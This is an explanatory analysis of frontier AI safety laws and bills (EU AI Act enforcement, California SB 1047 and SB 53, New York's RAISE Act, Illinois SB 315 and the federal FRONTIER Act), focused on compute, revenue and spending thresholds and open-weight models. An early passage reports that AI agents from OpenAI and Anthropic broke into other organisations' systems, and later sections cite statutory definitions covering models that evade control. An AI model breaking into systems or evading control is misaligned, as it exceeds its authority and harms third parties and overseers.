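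The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mätzler reports that developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

More than 30 companies received requests. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September, but that was probably the day the Commission publicly confirmed them. One set of questions concerned safety. Another concerned copyright and was aimed particularly at developers that had not published training summaries or joined voluntary talks (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Open-source developers are not exempt from publishing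 a summary, so they could receive such questions too.

The safety questions became more urgent after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

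Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act's model duties apply only to models on the EU market, but an agent can cause damage during a test before its developer releases it.

These reported steps are requests and warnings, not fines or recalls, and none has tested the open-source exemption. A recall would be less effective for an open-weight model, because copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

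## California and New York: from training cost to company revenue

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations applies regardless of what a developer spends or earns. Legislators in California and New York chose a compute threshold ten times higher and added a financial threshold, largely to spare start-ups. In their first bills, the financial threshold was based on the cost of training a model. The enacted laws use the company's revenue instead, so a laboratory with an enormous budget and no customers has only light duties.

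### How SB 1047 priced a model

SB 1047 was a California bill intended to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million.

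The developer would have calculated the cost, excluding salaries, from the average market price of cloud computing (rented time on another company's machines) at the start of training. It would have used that price even if it owned its chips, had negotiated a discount or had received free computing from an investor.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second takes about 28 million hours to perform 10^26. At $4 an hour, training a model with that many operations costs $111 million, and the bill would have applied. At $3 an hour, it costs $83 million, and the model would have been exempt. At $1.80 an hour, a developer could have used 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

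The bill's original test was 10^26 operations alone. Wiener added the cost condition while the bill was before the legislature. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to the AI newsletter Transformer.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the June 2024 version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the legislature might have to pass a new law if dangerous models came to cost less than $100 million to train. Lowering the compute threshold would have achieved little, because most models trained with less computing would also have cost less than $100 million.

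### Separate limits for fine-tuned models

A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning that met the compute threshold would normally have met the cost threshold too. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, three times the cost threshold.

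An earlier version of the bill set the limit at 25% of the computing used to train the original model. The final version set a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of the computing for a model trained with 10^26 operations but only 3% for one trained with 10^27. The European Commission later set the limit in its own rule on modifiers at one third of the original model's computing.

The Assembly committee saw a more serious problem with the fine-tuning limit. The original developer remained responsible for modified copies below the limit, but a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. The committee cited leaked figures, which it treated with caution, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth of that amount, could begin to change how its models behave.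 The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against every modification below the limit.

The final text may have narrowed this responsibility by accident, because it also added the $10 million cost condition to the definition of a fine-tuned "derivative". Under a literal reading, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $5,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The original developer's tests still had to address the risk that other people would fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards.

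### What the bill required of developers who publish weights

SB 1047 did not exempt open-weight models. Before training a covered model, every developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Starting in 2026, developers would have needed yearly outside audits.

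The bill would have prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer whose violation led to injury or damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model just above the threshold, 10% is about $10 million.

These duties applied equally to open and closed models, but open-weight developers would have found them harder to meet because they cannot block users or recall copies. They would therefore have needed stronger evidence that the model itself could not do great harm.

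### The dispute over open source

Much of the opposition came from investors, start-ups and open-source organisations. The venture capital firm a16z said in an open letter that the bill would stifle open-source AI (Fortune, 2024). According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents feared that companies like Meta would stop publishing models to avoid liability, leaving small firms that couldn't train their own with nothing to build on. A letter to Wiener published by House Science Committee Democrats made the same prediction and also objected that developers would have to add "kill switches" to their models.

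In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which publish or host open models, raised more specific objections. They compared a model's developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot guarantee that no criminal will use it to write a ransom note. They considered the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm too vague, and they expected start-ups and universities to reach the compute threshold soon.

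Wiener had already answered the objection about kill switches in an open letter on the website SafeSecureAI (2024), where he explained that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had open-sourced a model. The final text limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Wiener promised that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had substantially fine-tuned, and the bill's separate limits for fine-tuned models were meant to ensure this. The legislature also replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty of reasonable care.

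The worry about start-ups and universities had little basis, because the $100 million condition would have exempted them even after training runs of 10^26 operations became common. No existing open model was close to that threshold. According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth as much computing.

The objection about misuse was stronger. Misuse alone did not make a developer liable, but a court could have found that publishing the weights was itself careless because misuse was likely. The developer would have had to judge this before release and could not have corrected a mistake later. The word-processor comparison still understated what the developer could have known, since the bill required it to test for a short list of extreme harms.

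### The veto and size as a measure of danger

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) hardly discussed open source. He objected mainly that the bill used cost and computing to decide which models to regulate. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks.

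A 2022 experiment described in a later Assembly committee analysis gives some support to the point about specialised models. Researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Such a system very probably needs far less than 10^26 operations.

But Newsom's alternative of looking at the setting where a system is used suits a program that ranks job applicants better than a general model that might help someone make a weapon. It also works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer does not know where people will use them.

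An earlier version of SB 1047 used a test based more directly on danger, exempting developers who could show that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee removed the exemption. Developers can estimate computing power and cost before training, so both are useful for deciding who must run safety tests, even though neither measures danger directly.

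### New York's first version: total spending and distilled models

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The cost was again based on market prices for cloud computing, but it included only the final training run, so a developer could leave out the cost of earlier experiments.

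The duties applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. This measure was much narrower than one that counts everything a developer spends on AI development.

In the version that passed, the requirement of $100 million in total spending mattered only to developers of distilled models, because one ordinary frontier model above the cost threshold was already enough to meet it. The bill as introduced in the New York State Senate had combined the same total with a minimum of only $5 million for a single model.

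#### The distillation rule

A distilled model learns from a larger model's outputs, so it can be more capable than its own training compute suggests. RAISE's first version treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the larger model was an ordinary frontier model and the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations its training took. The definition also required the distilled model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, but did not say how similar. Developers often accept some loss of ability when they distil a model to make it cheaper to run, so this wording could have caused disputes.

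The rule would have worked best against a large laboratory that released small versions of its own models. If the laboratory spent $300 million on a large model and $8 million on distilling it into a smaller one, both would have been frontier models, and the laboratory would have owed the same duties for each.

The rule did little about firms that copy a rival's abilities cheaply. It would not have covered a start-up that distilled another company's model for $8 million. The result would have counted as a frontier model, but the start-up would not have been a large developer until it had made 13 such models, for a total of $104 million.

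#### Duties and open weights

Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep detailed test records and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons or autonomous criminal conduct. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

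New York's legislators exempted academic research at accredited universities, but not open-weight models. They counted letting others modify or copy a model as releasing it. A developer could pass its responsibilities to another company by transferring all its intellectual property rights in the model. Publishing weights under an open licence would not have met this condition, because the developer normally keeps its rights.

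The bill gave open-weight developers some protection against blame for misuse. If someone else caused the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

### SB 53: two tiers of frontier developer

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report warned against relying on a single threshold and recommended that policymakers be able to change both what the thresholds measure and where they are set. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, even though the bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

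The definitions in SB 53, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, no longer mention the cost of training:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to train one.
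- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, the companies it controls, and the companies under the same control. Their revenue counts even if it has nothing to do with AI. A retailer with $20 billion in sales that trained a frontier model through a small subsidiary would be a large frontier developer.

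The compute total includes the original training and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes later. There is no separate threshold for fine-tuning someone else's model. The definition of a frontier developer covers computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", so someone who modifies another developer's model very probably has to use more than 10^26 operations themselves to count as one.

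#### Duties in each tier

The final legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that large developers face stricter duties because they have more resources. The table sets out the main differences. Its information on the civil penalty limit comes from Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

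| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Respect protections for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
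| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic report lists the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Little of this information concerns danger. A developer can include all of it in the model card, a description many developers already publish with a model.

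A large developer's safety framework must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

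The developer sets its own standards but must follow the framework it publishes. It has to review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

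SB 53 requires disclosure, which a developer can provide whether or not it publishes the weights. The law does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model or require the developer to be able to shut one down.

#### From $100 million to $500 million

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the Assembly committee, so frontier developers with revenue between the two figures have only the basic duties. Legislators also dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

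The earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General change which developers the law covers. The final law instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send recommendations to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consult the open-source community, among others, and can recommend measures based on capability instead of compute or revenue.

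Only the legislature can make the changes, however, whereas the European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law.

### Why New York adopted California's terms

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Hochul and legislators agreed to align the act with California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

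Federal policy may also have encouraged a common approach. Hochul had signed the original act eight days after President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Matching California's law would make it harder to complain that companies faced conflicting state rules, but the timing does not show that the order caused the change.

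The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the first version of the law and replaced it with California's definitions, almost word for word. It dropped the cost threshold, the distillation rule and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. In one respect the new law covers more developers. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million now has basic duties, whereas the first version would have exempted it.

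New York kept some rules of its own. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and academic research at accredited universities remains exempt. Large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the programme's running costs, according to Gluck. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department can make rules to implement the law, which gives New York's regulators more influence over their state's law than California's have over SB 53.

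### Illinois as the third state

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It uses the same two thresholds as the other states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer has annual gross revenue above $500 million. The law firm Clark Hill confirms that the revenue figure includes affiliates and covers the previous calendar year.

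The Illinois law's main addition is that large developers must hire an independent outside auditor each year to check their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. The Illinois law begins to apply on 1 January 2027, but the duties to adopt a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later.

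The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that these laws reach any frontier developer whose models are available to users in the three states, so a developer cannot avoid them simply by being based elsewhere. Similar definitions reduce the cost of complying with all three laws, but they also mean that any weakness in the thresholds would affect all three states. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

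### A well-funded laboratory with no sales

The change from cost to revenue matters most for a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, because money from investors is not normally revenue. If such a laboratory spends $300 million on computing to train a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one.

The laboratory must report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It must also publish the basic report if it releases the model, but not if it uses the model only internally. It does not have to publish a safety framework or the results of any risk assessment, and it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to publish the basic report. Employees could still sue over retaliation, because California's whistleblower rules allow private claims, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

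SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would both have applied in full to this laboratory and required it to prepare a safety protocol before releasing the model.

The table compares the rules for three models. In each case, the developer and its affiliates have no revenue. The laboratory that made the $300 million model also made the distilled one, using fewer than 10^26 operations.

| Law or bill | 4 × 10^26 operations, $300 million | Distilled from that model, $8 million | 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million |
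|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Full duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, first version | Full duties | Full duties | Not covered |
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | Basic duties | Not a frontier model | Basic duties |

If the laboratory starts selling and its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028. An acquisition can also make it one, because the revenue of a company that controls the laboratory counts too. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control.

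A revenue threshold has practical advantages, because a company with large sales can more easily afford compliance staff and its revenue is easier to check than the cost of a training run. But a laboratory that can spend $300 million on training can also afford to write a safety framework. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a model can be stolen or misused, or can escape control, before anyone has paid for it. Newsom's objection to training cost as a measure of danger therefore applies at least as strongly to the revenue threshold in the law he signed.

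### A developer that gives its weights away

SB 53 contains no exemption for open-weight models. Under its definitions, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying, whether or not they pay. A company must therefore publish the basic report by the time it releases a frontier model's weights. If the company and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year from any source, including advertising, it also has all the duties of a large developer.

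The final RAISE Act uses the same definition of deployment, and the exemption Gluck identifies covers universities, not open weights. Illinois probably has no open-weight exemption either, since MultiState describes the three states' definitions as nearly identical.

A non-profit that gives its models away may remain in the lower tier. SB 53's definitions do not specify whether grants and donations count as gross revenue. If grants and donations do not count, a foundation could spend a billion dollars of donated money on a frontier model and have only the basic duties.

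Most of SB 53's duties are no harder for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, which no longer matters for a model once its weights are published. Reporting incidents is harder, because a company that publishes weights may not have the usage records in which a chatbot company can find signs of misuse, and may learn of an incident only from the news. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer isn't late merely because it could not see what users were doing.

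It is less clear what counts as an incident. One type is unauthorised access or changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury, but a licence that lets everyone download and modify the weights normally authorises those acts. Another is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, but the law does not explain how this applies to copies the developer never controlled. The developer would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a separate type of incident.

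The loss of New York's distillation rule matters particularly for open weights. As under the EU AI Act, a large laboratory can keep its frontier model private and publish a distilled model below the compute threshold. The laboratory still needs a safety framework for the private model, but it does not have to publish a report on the model that people can download. If someone uses the distilled model to cause serious harm, SB 53 encourages but does not require the laboratory to report the incident.

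## The FRONTIER Act and thresholds based on development spending

A laboratory that spends billions on AI and sells nothing has only light duties under a revenue threshold, whereas a threshold based on development spending can cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for a spending threshold in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a few months before California enacted SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, combines a spending threshold with compute and revenue criteria.

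### The case for regulating developers

In the paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, propose that a safety law should apply to a company because of the company's characteristics, such as its spending, rather than because one of its models met a technical criterion. The duties would cover all the company's risky activities, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff. Ball later joined the White House science office.

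Their first premise is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and it performs better with more computing time per answer. A training-compute threshold doesn't count this computing because it happens after training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered.

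Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that training compute is getting harder to count. Developers once used about 99% of it to teach a model to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share for later training at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to grow. Legislators have to decide whether to count the compute used for generating synthetic data, repeating work after a failed run, and learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions have answers, but expect states to answer them differently. The European Commission's guidelines settle several of them in considerable technical detail.

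The third premise is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also run hundreds of models, each below any compute threshold, as one system.

Banking law offers a precedent. US regulators supervise many financial firms as whole companies, with rules that vary by size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators instead approve individual products, which change slowly and rarely become more dangerous after manufacture. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is much more like banking.

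They consider two other approaches. A law could apply only to models with proven dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. A law could also regulate uses of AI, as a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have done. They argue that an employer might have needed a risk plan under that bill just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

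### A threshold of $1 billion a year

The paper's sample statute would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a new, well-funded laboratory would have duties before it trained its first large model.

The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. A legislature could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing, or require both a level of spending and a model above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the combined test a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the drawbacks of regulating by model.

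The paper predicts that a spending threshold would need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the set of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. A high threshold would also exempt start-ups and let regulators concentrate their limited expertise on a few firms. The paper estimates that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

### Small firms, borrowed weights and creative accounting

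A developer could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has remedies for this, such as the tests in banking and labour law for treating related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious when so few companies are involved. This is a good answer to sham subsidiaries, but it doesn't settle honest disputes about which costs count as AI development, such as the pay of a search company's engineers who work on both its advertising software and its language model.

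The more serious problem is a small firm with a dangerous model. The paper concedes that regulating large developers may not be enough if models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. Its authors "do not have any very good answer" to the risks from such models. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and they worry that restricting who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. They still want special rules for the largest developers, whose models would bring new risks first.

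Open weights make this problem harder. If a company spends $2 billion on a model and publishes the weights, a five-person firm can fine-tune the model for a few thousand dollars. The smaller firm then has most of the original model's abilities, but its own spending is too low for any plausible threshold to cover it. A law based on spending therefore has to address the risk through the first developer, before it publishes the weights.

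Better algorithms also let more firms reach a given ability without crossing a fixed spending threshold, because they reduce its cost. AI systems that automate research could speed this up. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of such automation to argue against compute thresholds, but if it makes research cheaper, it also weakens the case for their alternative.

### How the FRONTIER Act combines its thresholds

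Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, with four other House members on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

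The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, and nearly the same definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It then places developers in one of three tiers based on their revenue and spending.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on models and safety incidents |
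| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

A developer falls into a tier only if it meets all of that tier's conditions. The dollar figures include affiliates, cover the preceding 36 months, and are recalculated on the first day of each month. Spending $1 billion over 36 months averages about $333 million a year, a third of the yearly rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. The next table applies the test to five invented companies, all of which have trained a frontier model.

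| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales | $0 | $3 billion | Frontier developer |
| The same laboratory after its first sales | $60 million | $3 billion | Large |
| Fast-growing laboratory | $4 billion | $40 billion | Large |
| Retail chain | $60 billion | $400 million | Frontier developer |
| Technology group | $90 billion | $30 billion | Very large |

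The laboratory with no sales stays in the lowest tier despite spending $3 billion, because the higher tiers also require revenue. This gap is much smaller than the one under California's $500 million threshold, though a laboratory that spends this much could afford the heavier duties under either law. In the third row, a company that spends four times the required amount likewise avoids the strictest tier because its sales are too low.

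The retail chain benefits from the spending test. In California its sales alone would make it a large frontier developer.

Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, the bill counts only past spending. A new laboratory with $5 billion in the bank enters the large tier only after it has spent $1 billion, when it may already have finished its first model. A developer can also leave a tier. If its spending over 36 months falls below $1 billion, it no longer has to maintain a safety framework, even if thousands of people still use a model whose weights it published earlier.

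### What counts as spending

The bill counts costs paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Salaries and data therefore count along with computing. SB 1047 counted only the computing used to train a single model. The FRONTIER Act's total also includes spending on AI other than frontier models, so a carmaker that had trained a frontier model would have to include its spending on self-driving software.

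The list leaves out the cost of running a model for customers. Many developers train and serve models on the same chips, so they would have to divide the cost of the chips between training and serving. The bill doesn't explain how. A company near a threshold would have a reason to attribute as much of that cost as possible to serving customers.

Accounting methods make less difference. Suppose a developer buys $900 million of chips solely for training and spreads the cost evenly over five years in its accounts. After three years, the accounts would show $540 million of that cost, but the bill counts the full $900 million.

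Free computing probably doesn't count toward the threshold, because nobody has paid for it. An investor that owns data centres could therefore keep a laboratory's recorded spending down by giving it free computing instead of cash. If the investor controls the laboratory, however, the investor's own spending on AI development should count, because the two are affiliates. SB 1047 would have valued free computing at market rates.

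The definition of an affiliate may contain a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, it would leave out subsidiaries that a parent company owns directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court might well read it more broadly given the bill's purpose, but Congress would do better to correct the wording.

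### Duties in each tier

Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report resembles California's basic report but also covers any risk assessments done under the developer's safety framework. Developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so they may have no assessments to include.

All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. A developer in any tier that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, whereas California's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

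A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Each year it must hire an outside auditor, with no financial ties to the developer, to check whether it has done so. Normally every three months, it must send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. It must also register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and pay a fee.

A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. This organisation judges whether the company's promises are good enough, while the yearly auditor checks whether the company kept them. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verification organisation reports at least every six months, and the developer must respond to its recommendations within 14 days, but the bill sets no specific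 penalty for rejecting them. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Why releasing weights can count as a substantial modification

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. Publishing the weights of a new frontier model counts as deploying it, so the developer needs a report. The bill also covers cases where a company first sells access to a model and publishes the weights later. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and it gives releasing weights as an example.

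An assessment that relied on the developer's filters and account checks no longer applies once people can run the model themselves, even if the weights are the same as before release.

If a company offered a model through a paid service in January and published the weights in June, it would usually need a second report in June. That report would have to include the results of any assessments under the company's framework. Even if the results were bad, the bill would allow the release unless an emergency order prohibited it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, and those criteria could determine whether a company needs a new report to release the weights of an older, weaker frontier model.

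Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that developers report at regular intervals and before major decisions, so that the law would not have to define a new or modified model. The bill's quarterly summaries follow that approach, but its public reports still depend on each release.

Like California's law, the bill does not say whether loss of control of a model includes downloaded copies. The question matters more under this bill, because such a loss is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If downloaded copies count, the original developer would have to report every such case it learned about.

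The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also affects developers who argue that their weights add nothing new. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's open model gives the same answers. However, the definition's part on weapons covers only assistance that is not publicly available, and the developer could still argue that the rival's model has made that assistance available.

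### Emergency orders and downloaded copies

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry a prison sentence of up to ten years.

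An order can apply to particular ways of accessing a model. The Secretary could therefore forbid a company from publishing the weights but still let it sell access through its own servers.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also applies to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But an order would be less effective after the weights are published, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and works alone, but it might bind a website that keeps distributing them for the developer after learning of the order.

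### Thresholds that officials can only raise

The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but may not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted.

The power to raise the thresholds protects smaller developers as costs change. Inflation alone gradually brings more companies above a fixed monetary threshold, and cheaper chips bring more models above a fixed number of operations. If the thresholds never rose, a law meant for a few companies could eventually cover dozens.

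But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to account for better algorithms and set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. Better algorithms can make a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as an earlier one trained with 10^26. The right response would then be to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do. It is also unclear whether an Under Secretary who had raised a threshold too far could bring it back down. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold in either direction.

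The states could not easily fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive commentary, describes this as a limit on new state laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill would block. If the summary is right, the retail chain in the table would no longer have a state duty to publish a safety framework, and the bill would not impose a federal one.

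### The June draft

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much longer discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan dated 2 June. The draft used the same compute threshold and the same wording on releasing weights, but it had no spending test. Instead, a developer needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one.

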